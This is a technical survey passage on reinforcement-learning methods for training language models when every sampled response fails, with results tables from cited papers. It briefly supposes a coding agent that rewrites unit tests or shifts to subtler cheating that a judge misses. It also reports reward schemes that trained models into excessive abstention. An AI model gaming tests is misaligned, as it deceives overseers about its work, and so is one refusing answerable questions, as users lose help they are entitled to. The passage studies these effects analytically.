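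In the third group, GRPO reinforces the response that scored 0.30, while CoRPO penalizes it, but less than the others. An acceptability gate would set all four rewards to zero and lose the ranking. A floor also reduces the effect of judge noise. In the second group, the four responses get nearly the same penalty, so it hardly matters which one the judge scored highest.

The drawback is that CoRPO reinforces rare successes less strongly. If four responses score 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, subtracting the group mean gives the good one +0.6, but CoRPO gives it only +0.2. Garg and colleagues consider this a benefit, because it keeps a few lucky successes from dominating the update. On a hard prompt, however, a rare success may be the most useful response the model has produced.

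The CoRPO paper gives an example from training a model to judge code. The model compared two solutions to a problem, preferred the wrong one, and got a reward of −1. The group's average was −1.125, so subtracting the mean gave this mistake an advantage of +0.125. CoRPO, with a floor of 0 on the baseline, gave it an advantage of −1. If the group's rewards were seven of −1 and one of −2, which would produce that average, GRPO would reinforce seven wrong judgments because the eighth scored lower.

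Garg and colleagues have a second argument for the floor. The average of eight rewards is an estimate of the model's usual performance on a prompt, and when it is too low, every advantage in the group is too high. To measure the usual performance accurately, they sampled 128 responses to each of 80 tasks, then repeatedly drew groups of eight. The group mean was too low about half the time. CoRPO never set the baseline too low on medium or hard tasks, but on the hard ones this was inevitable, because the floor was above the model's usual performance on all of them. CoRPO replaces a baseline that can be too high or too low with one that errs only by being too high. Garg and colleagues accept this because they think advantages that are too low do less harm than ones that are too high, and may encourage exploration.

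### How CoRPO performed

Garg and colleagues tested the floor by training Qwen3-8B to compare two solutions to a problem, one right and one wrong. The model rated each solution −2, −1, 1 or 2. Its reward depended on how far the rating of the right solution exceeded that of the wrong one:

| Right solution's rating minus wrong solution's | Reward |
|---|---|
| 3 or 4 | 1 |
| 1 or 2 | 0.5 |
| −2 to 0 | −1 |
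| −4 or −3 | −2 |

Separate models were trained on code and on mathematics. In a representative batch from early in a GRPO run, 18% of rollouts were failures with positive advantages. So GRPO does reinforce failures, at least when the reward distinguishes bad failures from worse ones. Giving every wrong judgment the same reward would also have prevented this reinforcement, without changing the baseline.

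The table shows final results as percentages. Mean@16 is the average accuracy over 16 attempts per problem, and pass@16 is the share of problems with at least one correct attempt in 16.

| Trained on | Tested on | Mean@16, GRPO | Mean@16, CoRPO | Pass@16, GRPO | Pass@16, CoRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Code | 67.1 | 65.5 | 87.8 | 87.2 |
| Code | Mathematics | 60.2 | 61.7 | 88.8 | 90.1 |
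| Mathematics | Mathematics | 63.0 | 61.5 | 89.3 | 88.4 |
| Mathematics | Code | 47.0 | 47.2 | 83.4 | 83.9 |

CoRPO did slightly worse in the domain it was trained on and slightly better in the other. Garg and colleagues conclude that it learns more general reasoning, but the test sets had only 157 mathematics problems and 196 coding problems. When CoRPO was trained on code and tested on mathematics, its pass@16 gain was 1.3 points, or two problems. When it was trained on mathematics and tested on code, the gain was 0.5 points, or one problem, and the mean@16 gain was only 0.2 points. These results suggest that a floor reduces accuracy only slightly, but they are weak evidence that it improves generalization.

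CoRPO also learned hard problems more slowly. Midway through training on code, its pass@16 on hard problems was 75.6%, compared with 87.0% for GRPO. By the end, CoRPO had risen to 80.9% and GRPO had fallen to 81.7%.

The experiment did not test the hardest practical question, which is where to put the floor. Garg and colleagues call the choice "inherently open" and suggest two guides: the cutoff that a well-calibrated reward would use, and the model's average reward on tasks of medium difficulty. Their floor of 0 satisfied both. It cleanly separated right judgments from wrong ones because no reward lay between −1 and 0.5, whereas a judge's scores for essays have no such gap.

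A badly placed floor may still do less damage than a badly placed gate. Suppose a judge wrongly scores one of four bad essays at 0.72 and the others below 0.7. With a pass/fail gate at 0.7, GRPO would give that essay an advantage of +1.73, while CoRPO with a floor at 0.7 would give it +0.02.

*From Absolute to Relative* (Niu, He and colleagues, 2026) limits the reinforcement of failures without a floor. Its method ranks the responses in a group, even when every answer is wrong, but caps the advantage of any wrong answer at +0.001. This still penalises the lower-ranked failures but gives the best failure almost no reinforcement.

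### Penalizing every response in a tied group

When all the responses in a group fail with the same reward, CoRPO penalises them all instead of pausing. For example, if all eight rewards are −1 and the floor is 0, each response gets an advantage of −1 and becomes less likely. This follows from the formula, but Garg and colleagues did not test it. They used dynamic sampling to discard tied groups in both the GRPO and CoRPO runs, so their results only cover groups with unequal rewards.

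A developer who adds a floor also has to reconsider GRPO's division by the standard deviation, σ. In the near-tied group above, σ is 0.0071, so dividing would turn a penalty of −0.60 into about −85. In a tied group, σ is zero, and code that adds 0.0001 to avoid dividing by zero would turn −0.70 into −7,000. The CoRPO formula leaves the division out.

*NGRPO* (2025) keeps the division and adds one imaginary response with the maximum reward to each group. A group of eight zero rewards then gains a ninth reward of one, which gives each real response an advantage of −0.33. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) uses several imaginary rewards in a similar way and proves that the real responses in a tied group then all have advantages with the same sign.

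These methods signal that every response was bad, but not which was worst. The model may not learn much from that, since subtracting a constant from every reward does not change the average direction of the update. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that constant baselines of 0 and 1 gave accuracy comparable to GRPO's. Two other methods try to get more signal from a tied group by using the model's own probabilities to penalize some mistakes, or some parts of a mistake, more than others.

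### Weighting mistakes by confidence

The method of Feng and colleagues, called LENS (Likelihood Estimation with Negative Samples), penalizes wrong answers more heavily when the model was confident in them. They derive it by treating the model as its own grader. If π is the probability that the model gives a certain answer, they interpret

p = π / D

as the model's estimate that the answer is right. D depends on the question, and is smaller when more answers would be correct. They then ask how to change the weights so that these estimates fit the verifier's verdicts as well as possible, the standard statistical method of maximum likelihood. The resulting update gives a right answer a weight of +1 and a wrong answer a weight of

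−p / (1 − p)

This is the negative of the model's implicit odds that the answer was right. A wrong answer gets almost no penalty if those odds were very low and a very large penalty if they were very high.

Applying this to language models requires some approximations. The probability of a long response is tiny and depends mostly on its length, so LENS uses c_i, the geometric mean of the probabilities of its tokens. In a group with no right answers, it sets D to twice the largest c_i, which gives each response the reward

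r_i = −(1/G) × c_i / (2c_max − c_i)

LENS then subtracts the group's mean reward and multiplies the result by 0.25, because a difference in confidence is a weaker signal than a verifier's verdict. For four wrong answers:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence (c_i) | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Reward | −0.250 | −0.194 | −0.150 | −0.114 |
| Reward minus mean | −0.073 | −0.017 | +0.027 | +0.063 |
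| Final advantage | −0.018 | −0.004 | +0.007 | +0.016 |

All four rewards are negative, but subtracting the mean makes two of the advantages positive, so LENS reinforces the wrong answers in which the model was least confident. This brings back the relative grading that CoRPO removes, but based on confidence instead of quality.

Feng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the smaller Qwen-2.5-3B-Base on competition mathematics, with 16 responses per problem, and averaged two runs.

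| Model | Method | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | GRPO | 54.09 | 72.70 |
| Llama | LENS | 56.63 | 75.34 |
| Qwen | GRPO | 67.06 | 82.67 |
| Qwen | LENS | 68.59 | 84.44 |

LENS also changes the rewards of wrong answers in mixed groups, so these gains do not all come from failed groups. An ablation with Llama and a different training set separated the two effects. Pass@1 rose from 56.88 with GRPO to 57.42 when LENS changed only mixed groups, 58.14 when it changed only failed groups, and 58.64 when it changed both. Most of the gain therefore came from failed groups, though each figure comes from a single training run.

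That gain is surprisingly large. With 16 responses per group, the published formula limits advantages in a failed group to 0.016 in either direction, while advantages in mixed groups are typically around 1. Updates that small would have to be very consistent to add more than a point of accuracy.

### Weighting tokens by entropy

RL-ZVP, short for Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Variance Prompts, is the method that Le and colleagues propose. It varies the penalty from token to token within a response. For each position t, it measures the entropy H_t, which is high when the model was torn between many possible next tokens and low when it was nearly sure of one. If every response in the group is wrong, the advantage of a token is

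A_t = −α (H_max − H_t)

where H_max is the highest entropy in that response and α is 0.1. If every response is right, the advantage is +αH_t. Groups with both right and wrong answers get their usual GRPO advantages.

Suppose a wrong answer contains tokens with entropies of 0.1, 0.5 and 2.0, and 2.0 is the maximum. RL-ZVP gives them advantages of −0.19, −0.15 and 0. It does not penalise the most uncertain token because Le and colleagues regard such tokens as the points where a line of reasoning branches. They want to discourage the model from repeating a failed solution but still let it return to that point and take a different branch.

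The published method applies this formula only when the rewards tie. *Prism-GRPO* (2026), a paper on robot control that uses RL-ZVP for comparison, instead checks whether every attempt failed. That version would still work if an extra reward term, such as a length penalty, broke the tie.

The strongest case so far against skipping ties comes from Le and colleagues, who trained two Qwen3 models and tested them on six mathematics benchmarks. Compared with GRPO, RL-ZVP raised average accuracy by 2.84 points for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 5.15 points for the 8-billion-parameter one. It also did better than dynamic sampling and GRESO, which skip ties. On the larger model, it beat the better of these two methods by an average of 5.51 points, even though they used four to five times as many rollouts to make the same number of updates. The training problems were so hard at first that only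 about 2% of prompts gave a useful group, so filling a batch took roughly 50 times the usual sampling.

The ablation complicates the explanation. It used the smaller model and averaged accuracy over three of the benchmarks:

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full RL-ZVP | 49.90 |
| Without the penalty on all-wrong groups | 47.75 |
| Without the reward for all-right groups | 47.25 |
| With +1 and −1 in place of the entropy formula | 46.88 |
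| GRPO | 46.79 |

Penalizing only all-wrong groups gained less than half a point over GRPO, and the version with a uniform reward or penalty gained almost nothing. This weakens the case for the simplest fixed standard, which gives every failure the same penalty. The evidence is not conclusive, because replacing the formula with +1 and −1 also changed the strength of the updates, and the results depend heavily on that strength. RL-ZVP did no better than GRPO with α at 0.05, and did worse with α at 0.30.

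The 3.1-point gain in this table may also be partly luck. About 70% of it comes from AMC23, which has only 40 problems. Le and colleagues also report each method's best result during training on all three benchmarks, instead of its final one. Still, RL-ZVP again beat GRPO on average accuracy when they repeated the comparison with a different training set.

*Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found a smaller gain from entropy-based shaping of tied groups on grade-school mathematics problems. With three random seeds, accuracy rose from 77.60% to 78.64%, an increase not much larger than the variation between seeds.

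Entropy also gives little information about which part of a solution was wrong. *EP-GRPO* split answers to 500 competition problems into steps and had a language model check each step without knowing whether the final answer was right. In the wrong answers, 51.5% of the steps were correct, so penalising the whole response also discourages a lot of sound reasoning. This happens in mixed groups too, but there the right answers may contain the same steps and offset the penalty by reinforcing them, which can't happen in a failed group because it has no right answers.

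*On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) found signs of this damage even in mixed groups. The probability of correct responses rose least, and sometimes fell, on questions where the wrong responses were partly correct. *Beyond Entropy* (2026) replaces entropy with a signal meant to estimate whether each token is correct. In a test that used only tied groups for training, its method beat RL-ZVP by 3.2% on average.

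### Where the probability goes

The probabilities of all possible responses add up to one, so making some less likely makes others more likely. When a sampled group contains both right and wrong responses, the probability that the wrong ones lose can go to the right ones. If every sampled response is wrong and gets a penalty, at least some of the lost probability goes to responses that nobody has scored, which may be just as bad.

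*Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) works out the effect in a simplified model that chooses among complete responses. Each response b has a raw score h_b, and the model converts these scores into probabilities π_b. Let S be the sum of the advantages in the group and η the size of the training step. The raw scores then change by

Δh_b = η (A_b − S π_b)

with A_b equal to zero for responses that were not in the group. Under GRPO, S is zero, so the raw scores of unsampled responses stay the same. If every sampled response gets a penalty, S is negative and the raw scores of all unsampled responses rise. They rise most for the responses that were already most likely.

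Suppose a question has four possible answers, and the group consists of one sample each of answers 1 and 2. Both are wrong and get an advantage of −1, so S is −2. With η at 0.1, the probabilities change as follows:

| Answer | Correct? | Sampled? | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Yes | 60.0% | 60.6% |
| 2 | No | Yes | 15.0% | 13.8% |
| 3 | No | No | 20.0% | 20.6% |
| 4 | Yes | No | 5.0% | 5.0% |

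The correct answer gains no probability, and the model's most likely wrong answer becomes more likely despite its penalty. This is partly due to chance, because if both samples had been answer 1, its probability would have fallen. Real models also share weights across responses, so penalising one response can affect others less predictably. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) shows that a penalty can change the model's confidence in answers to other prompts, and that large negative updates can push a model into degenerate text.

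According to *BroRL* (2025), when the rewards in a batch add up to a negative number, such a shift helps if the unsampled correct options are more concentrated, meaning that a few of them hold a lot of probability. It hurts if unsampled incorrect options dominate, as answer 3 does in the example. The second case is likely for a prompt that the model has just failed 16 times out of 16.

Supporters of penalties see the same shift as exploration. Le and colleagues argue that lowering the probability of failed answers encourages the model to try other paths, and their formula spares the uncertain tokens where those paths begin. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* also describes the increased probability of unsampled responses as an incentive to explore, although it acknowledges that overconfident wrong answers can become more likely too. Garg and colleagues rely on penalties mainly at the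 start of training. The group mean served as the baseline for about 30% of CoRPO's samples early on and 80% later, as more group means exceeded the floor.

LENS largely avoids the problem because its advantages in a failed group add up to zero, but it reinforces some wrong answers. In this simplified model, only a pause avoids both effects. When a method trains on a failed group's own responses and its advantages add up to zero without all being zero, it reinforces at least one failure. If it reinforces no failure, the sum is negative and unscored responses gain probability.

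A penalty can shift probability to another unacceptable behavior, and how much this matters depends on the scorer. In mathematics, if the probability shifts to another wrong answer, that answer becomes more likely to appear in a later group, where the verifier will mark it wrong too, so the search can correct itself, though it may be slow. A coding agent penalized for rewriting unit tests might shift to a subtler way of cheating, and if the judge doesn't detect it, the next update will reinforce it.

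## The case for supplying an acceptable example

Neither a pause nor a penalty shows the model what an acceptable response looks like. Supporters of a third option conclude that when every response in a group fails, the developer should give the model something different to learn from. The developer could add easier problems, give the model a solution or a hint, or change the task so that an honest admission of failure counts as acceptable.

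The aim is to get at least one acceptable response into the group. If one response in eight is acceptable, GRPO gives it an advantage of +2.65, and ordinary training can continue from there.

### A task with no reward at all

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied a task that a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, never solved. The prompt lists the connections in a star-shaped graph, whose branches run outward from a central node, and the model has to write the path from the center to the tip of one branch. The task needs no outside knowledge, and researchers can set its difficulty by changing the number and length of the branches. The main version had ten branches of length ten.

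Prakash and Buvanesh tried four training methods:

- Dr. GRPO, which rewards only the final answer.
- VinePPO, which splits a response into steps and credits each step for how much it improves the model's chance of success.
- Progress Rewards, which also credits steps, but measures the chance of success with a separate model called a prover.
- Best-of-N training, which aims for at least one right answer in N attempts (eight here) and so encourages variety.

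All four methods stayed at zero success, even though the two step-level methods trained for about five times as long as the others. They all solved a version with three branches of length three, where the model started with a success rate of about 20%, so faulty code is unlikely to explain the failures.

Step-level credit is supposed to provide a dense reward, meaning feedback throughout a response instead of only at the end. The credit for a step is

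A_step = V(after the step) − V(before the step)

where V is the chance of reaching the right answer from that point. VinePPO estimates V by letting the model finish the response three times from each point. If the model never succeeds from anywhere, V is zero everywhere and so is every difference. The reward is dense only for a model that already succeeds now and then.

A stronger prover can produce nonzero differences, but training may still fail. Prakash and Buvanesh tried one that solved about 65% of the ten-by-ten problems and another that solved about 85%. These provers gave nonzero credit to roughly 50% and 60% of steps, respectively, but the model still never solved the task, and its responses often turned into repeated characters or words. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the provers behaved too differently from the model in training. A step that helps the prover may not help a model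 that cannot continue from it.

Best-of-N training also led to repeated characters. This happened even on a version with five branches of length five, which Dr. GRPO can solve. Prakash and Buvanesh blame large negative updates, which they say arise when the failure probability p is close to 1. The formula they give for the weight on a failure is

N (1 − p^(N−1)) / (1 − p^N)

With N at 8, the weight lies between 7 and 8 whatever the failure rate, so it is large on easy problems too. A more likely difference is that a hard problem has no successes to offset the weight, so the lost probability can go to unscored text, including gibberish. Capping the weights at 3 did not produce success on the ten-by-ten task. A stronger drift penalty prevented the gibberish on the five-by-five version, but the success rate remained zero.

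### Adding easier problems

Prakash and Buvanesh solved the problem by mixing easier graphs into the training set in equal proportion and training with unmodified Dr. GRPO.

| Easier graphs added | Ten-by-ten task | What the model's reasoning showed |
|---|---|---|
| Five branches of length five | Solved | Not described |
| Two branches of length five | Not solved | It often explored two branches and then answered |
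| Five branches of length two | Not solved | It looked up the answer in the list, with no backtracking |
| All three kinds | Solved | Not described |

In the two unsuccessful mixtures, the training reward leveled off near 0.5 because the model solved the easy half and none of the hard half. The easy version in each mixture allowed a shortcut that fails on the large graph. The five-by-five version probably worked because it requires the full procedure of following a branch to its end, going back and trying another. The weaker of the two provers had trained only on five-by-five graphs but solved 65% of the ten-by-ten ones, which supports this explanation.

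Prakash and Buvanesh recommend including every available level of difficulty because it is hard to know in advance which easy problems will teach a useful procedure. But they tested one small model on one puzzle, and the hard version was a larger copy of the easy one. They also excluded supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate worked solutions, because they wanted to isolate methods designed for zero reward. So the study doesn't show whether easier problems work better than worked solutions.

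Adding easier problems can even reduce a model's gains on the hard ones. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) collected mathematics problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts. After reinforcement learning on 256 of these problems alone, the model's pass@1 on them was 13.6%. Adding 256 easier problems reduced this to 8.2%, and adding about 1,000 reduced it to 2.2%. The easier problems did raise pass@1 on the AIME 2025 competition, from 49.6% to 57.2% and 61.9% respectively.

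Qu and colleagues attribute the harm to *ray interference*, a tendency of reinforcement learning to keep improving on problems that already earn reward, which hinders progress on those that don't. Part of the harm may also come from less practice on the hard problems, which made up only about a fifth of the largest mixture. In a smaller test with one hard problem and one easy one, learning on the hard problem was slightly faster when the easy one was closely related and considerably slower when it was unrelated. This fits the graph results, where only closely related problems helped.

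### Inserting a teacher's solution

If no suitable easier problem exists, a developer can borrow a solution from a stronger model. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight-Anchored Policy Optimization*, do this only when the whole group fails. Their method, HAPO, samples N responses, counts the successes S, and estimates the model's success rate as

c = (1 + S) / (2 + N)

With eight responses, c is 0.1 if none succeeds and 0.2 if one does. The threshold starts at 0.15, so at first a group gets help only if all eight responses fail. The teacher's solution then replaces the lowest-scoring response, and the model trains to imitate that solution. HAPO still penalizes the seven remaining failures, but the same update raises the probability of a solution known to be correct.

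Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B using solutions from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. They built on TRAPO, which puts a teacher's solution in every group. They measured average accuracy across six mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO, without a teacher | 25.66 |
| TRAPO | 24.87 |
| TRAPO, replacing the worst response in every group | 23.80 |
| TRAPO, replacing it only when all eight fail | 28.90 |
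| The same, with help withdrawn on a schedule | 27.64 |

Adding a solution to every group did slightly worse than adding none, while adding one only when every response in the group had failed did better than either. Wu and colleagues explain that a solution to a problem the model already handles adds little and displaces a response the model could have learned from. Each figure comes from a single run, and they advise treating differences of about a point on a single benchmark as noise. Waiting for failure improved scores by about five points on average, which is unlikely to be noise alone.

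The help also needs a cutoff, because otherwise the gate would stay open on problems the model never learns to solve, and the model would keep imitating the teacher. In a longer run without a cutoff, entropy rose sharply after about 100 steps and training collapsed. HAPO prevents this by lowering the threshold until it falls below 0.1, the lowest possible value of c. After that, groups in which every sample still fails get no update, so the method eventually pauses on those groups.

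Training on borrowed text risks collapse because the text contains steps and phrasings the model would rarely produce. Qu and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning alone on complete human-written solutions left their model with a pass@1 of 2.0% on the hard problems, compared with 13.6% after reinforcement learning without those solutions. On AIME 2025, fine-tuning lowered pass@1 from 48.1% before training to 33.9%.

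Supplying an example also requires a teacher, which in HAPO's experiments was about 40 times the size of the model it helped. A company training the strongest available model has no such teacher, although it may have human-written solutions. For an essay or a piece of advice, someone would have to write or choose an acceptable example, and training would then favor that person's idea of a good answer.

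### Giving a hint

A hint uses borrowed text without training the model to imitate it. Qu and colleagues call their version Privileged On-Policy Exploration (POPE). "Privileged" means that the model gets information it won't have in actual use, and "on-policy" means that the model writes the trained responses itself. The method works as follows:

1. Take a human-written solution to a problem the model fails.
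2. Find the shortest opening section, from a few evenly spaced lengths, that lets the model reach the right answer at least once.
3. Add that section to the prompt and instruct the model to continue from it.
4. Train on an equal mixture of the problems with and without hints.

On the hard problems, tested without hints, POPE reached 15.5% pass@1 and 42.5% pass@16, compared with 13.6% and 32.9% for ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problems. It also greatly reduced the harm from adding easier problems to the training mixture. With about 1,000 easier problems included, pass@1 was 14.0% after training with hints and 2.2% after training without them.

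Qu and colleagues suggest that practice with a hint helps the model solve problems without one because it often goes back over the hint as it reasons, and so learns to succeed from earlier points that it might reach on its own. To test this, they told the model not to repeat or refer to the hint. It then did better on problems with hints and worse on the same problems without them, as their explanation predicts.

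*Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same restriction as HAPO and turns hints on only when a group contains no success. In both this method and POPE, however, the update raises the probability of a response given the problem and the hint, while users will provide only the problem. Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Context GRPO*, correct for the mismatch by multiplying each advantage by a ratio:

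ρ = π(y | x) / π_old(y | x, hint)

Here π_old is the model that wrote the response y, and π is the model being updated. The ratio is small when the response would have been unlikely without the hint. Suppose a hint raises the success rate from p = 1% to q = 50%. Agrawal and colleagues prove that, averaged over whole responses, the correction multiplies the credit for a success by p/q, or 0.02, and the penalty for a failure by (1 − p)/(1 − q), or 1.98.

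This correction removes the mismatch, but it also removes much of the hint's benefit. The fully corrected update has the same average as the update without a hint, which is tiny when the model almost never succeeds. A hint can make the update easier to estimate from a few samples, but it can't make the average update larger. The actual algorithm applies the ratio token by token and limits its effect, so it doesn't follow this calculation exactly.

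The experiments used 595 problems from MATH that the model had failed in all 64 attempts. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the corrected method reached an average pass@1 of 31.7% on three benchmarks, compared with 27.8% for GRPO and 30.3% for the researchers' own implementation of POPE. Uncorrected hints sometimes hurt smaller models. With 1.5 billion parameters, one method that used uncorrected hints scored 16.4%, compared with 17.6% for GRPO and 19.4% for the corrected method. The results for smaller models come from single runs.

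The correction helped less on the failed problems themselves. At 3 billion parameters, pass@1 on the 595 training problems was 1.0% with GRPO, 1.3% with the corrected method and 6.1% with POPE. The corrected method still had the best benchmark average of the three. The choice of method may therefore depend on whether a developer wants the model to master particular failed tasks or to perform better in general.

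### Turning failures into exercises

The model's own failed attempts can also serve as training material, without a teacher. *Learning from Failures* (Ren, Lou and colleagues, 2026) puts a failed answer back into the prompt next to the original question. The model then writes eight new answers, a verifier checks them, and GRPO compares them as usual. A small slip is easier to fix than a hopeless approach, so the success rate of these retries indicates how close the first attempt was. Confidence-weighted penalties, by contrast, try to distinguish among failures without generating more answers.

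Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on a mixture of ordinary problems and correction exercises. The model averaged 64.38% accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 59.83% when trained with GRPO. The exercises require additional responses, but GRPO reached only 61.10% with twice as many responses per question and 59.66% with twice as many questions per batch.

The method also needs an additional penalty for when an exercise contains a correct answer and the model replaces it with a wrong one. Without this penalty, average accuracy fell to 57.41%, below plain GRPO.

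This is only indirect evidence about groups in which every attempt fails, because the method prioritizes prompts of medium difficulty, where the model sometimes succeeds. Removing this preference lowered the average to 60.98%. If every first attempt fails, a correction exercise helps only when at least one retry succeeds, because otherwise the retries form a second tied group.

Hu and colleagues restart failed attempts partway through instead. From all the failed responses to a prompt, they select the opening section with the lowest average entropy, on the theory that coherent reasoning tends to be more confident. The model then continues from that point in a later batch. Compared with GRPO on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, this method alone raised average pass@1 by 0.9 points but lowered pass@16 by 1.2 points, perhaps because repeated restarts from similar points made the responses less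 varied. The method did much better when combined with a bonus for unusual correct answers, but most of that gain came from the bonus.

### Rewarding an honest refusal

If a model can't solve a problem, its best response may be to say so. A standard pass-or-fail reward gives "I don't know" the same zero as a confident wrong answer. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, argues that such rewards select against abstaining because only a guess has a chance of being rewarded. A developer can change this by counting honest abstention as acceptable. A group of sampled responses with no correct solution could then still contain one worth reinforcing, including on tasks where only cheating would otherwise earn a reward.

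A simple reward scheme gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. As *TIAR* (2026) points out, abstaining then has a higher expected reward than answering whenever the model's success rate is below 50%. GRPO strengthens the incentive to abstain early in training. If seven responses are wrong and one abstains, the abstention gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a correct answer would get in its place.

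Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, call the result the "abstention trap". Early in training, wrong answers and abstentions often appear together without a correct answer, so the model learns to abstain before it learns to answer. Once it abstains every time, all groups tie and learning stops. Their proposed reward depends on whether anyone in the group succeeded:

| Response | Fixed reward | KARL, at least one correct answer in the group | KARL, no correct answer in the group |
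|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1 | +1 | Cannot occur |
| Abstains | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Wrong | −1 | −1 | −1 |

KARL rewards abstention only in groups with no correct answer. In the first stage of training, it also uses an ordinary pass-or-fail reward on part of the data. Under that reward, wrong answers and abstentions both earn zero, so the scores in a group without a correct answer are tied and the group has no effect on training. KARL thus pauses on many failed groups early in training and rewards abstention more widely later.

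Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on NaturalQuestions, a set of factual questions, with these results:

| Method | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training, told to abstain if unsure | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| Pass-or-fail reward | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| Fixed reward for abstaining | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |

KARL cut wrong answers from 55.3% to 16.7% and still gave more correct answers than the untrained model. But its share of correct answers was 13.6 percentage points lower than that of the model trained with a pass-or-fail reward, so it abstained on many questions that the same base model could have learned to answer. The fixed reward was much worse on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which abstained on 83.0% of questions and answered 11.9% correctly, down from 23.0% before training.

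Excessive refusal can also reinforce itself under KARL's rule. Suppose the model's success rate on a question is p, and k other responses in the group attempt an answer. Abstaining then has a higher expected reward than attempting whenever

(1 − p)^k > p

This is true only if the success rate is below about 20% with seven other attempts, or below 50% with one. If every other response abstains, abstaining is the safer choice unless the model is certain to be right. As the model abstains more often, training produces less evidence that it could have answered, and the rule favors abstaining even more. The first stage of training is therefore important because it gives the model a chance to learn answers before abstention becomes common.

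Other methods try to control refusals directly. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) lowers the reward for abstaining when the model abstains more often than its estimated ability justifies. *Abstain-R1* (2026) gives −1 for abstaining on an answerable question and 0 for a wrong answer, so a wrong guess is penalized less than an unnecessary refusal. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two values in the part of its reward that scores the answer. These last two methods rely on knowing whether each question is answerable, but an answerable question can still be beyond a particular model's ability. In that case, both rewards still favor a guess over an honest refusal.

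The size of the penalty for wrong answers matters too. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on grade-school mathematics with rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer. Answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the model's accuracy exceeds λ/(1 + λ). When the penalty was set to make this cutoff 90%, the model came to abstain even on problems it had always solved.

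## Whether small reward differences are judge noise

One argument for skipping is that the small score differences within near-tied groups are mostly judge error, which GRPO amplifies to full strength, so the update pushes the model in an arbitrary direction. The amplification follows from GRPO's formula. The rest of the argument depends on how large the judge's errors are and whether they point the same way from one prompt to the next.

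### How much of an update reflects quality

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, write a judge's score as the sum of two parts:

r_i = f_i + ε_i

Here f_i is the true quality of response i, and ε_i is the judge's error, with variance τ². If the errors have nothing to do with quality, the two variances add up. The standard deviation of the rewards in a large group is then

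σ = √(Var f + τ²)

GRPO divides by σ, so the average squared advantage is 1 whether the spread comes from quality or from error. The correlation between advantage and quality shows how much of that push is deserved. The error adds nothing to the covariance between reward and quality, which is therefore just Var f. Dividing by both standard deviations gives

corr(A, f) = Var f / (√Var f × σ) = √(Var f / (Var f + τ²))

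The table applies this to two groups of responses scored by a judge with a typical error of 0.05. In one group the responses are almost equally good, and in the other they differ widely in quality.

| | Near-tied group | Wide group |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of true quality (√Var f) | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| Spread of the scores (σ) | 0.054 | 0.304 |
| Correlation of advantage with quality | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Share of the advantages' variance due to quality | 14% | 97% |
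| Typical advantage with division | 1 | 1 |
| Typical advantage without division | 0.054 | 0.304 |

Dividing by σ causes a problem when the algorithm combines groups, because it gives a group with an unreliable ranking as much influence as a group with a reliable one. It doesn't make the ranking inside a group worse, and the correlation would be the same without it.

Even the near-tied group contains some information. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, give a formula for the chance that GRPO pushes a response in the right direction. For a response whose quality is one standard deviation from the group's average, it is

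P(correct sign) = Φ( (√Var f / τ) / √(1 − 1/G) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With eight responses per group, the chance is about 67% in the near-tied group and almost 100% in the wide one. An update on the near-tied group is therefore wrong about such a response a third of the time, but it still does better than a coin toss.

A judge's errors matter here only if they differ between responses. If a judge scores every answer to one prompt 0.05 too low, subtracting the group's mean removes the error. If the judge made an independent error of about 0.05 on each response, fewer than one group in a hundred would score as close together as the four responses that received 0.10, 0.12, 0.11 and 0.11. So either the judge's errors are mostly shared by the whole group, or they are smaller than 0.05 for responses of this kind. A threshold based on a judge's average error can therefore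 mistake real differences for noise, or the reverse.

### Training without the division

If amplified error noticeably harms training, results should improve when a developer subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, as in Dr. GRPO. Li and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 10,000 prompts from real users. They sampled eight responses to each prompt and scored them with a learned reward model, a network that predicts how good a response is. They compared training with and without the division, using one reward for quality alone and two that also favored variety. The table gives win rates in percent, as judged by GPT-4o.

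| Reward | AlpacaEval, with division | AlpacaEval, without | Creative writing, with division | Creative writing, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 48.7 | 52.6 | 61.1 | 68.1 |
| Quality and distinct wording | 48.5 | 53.8 | 65.3 | 71.9 |
| Quality and distinct meaning | 51.6 | 55.2 | 69.7 | 68.8 |

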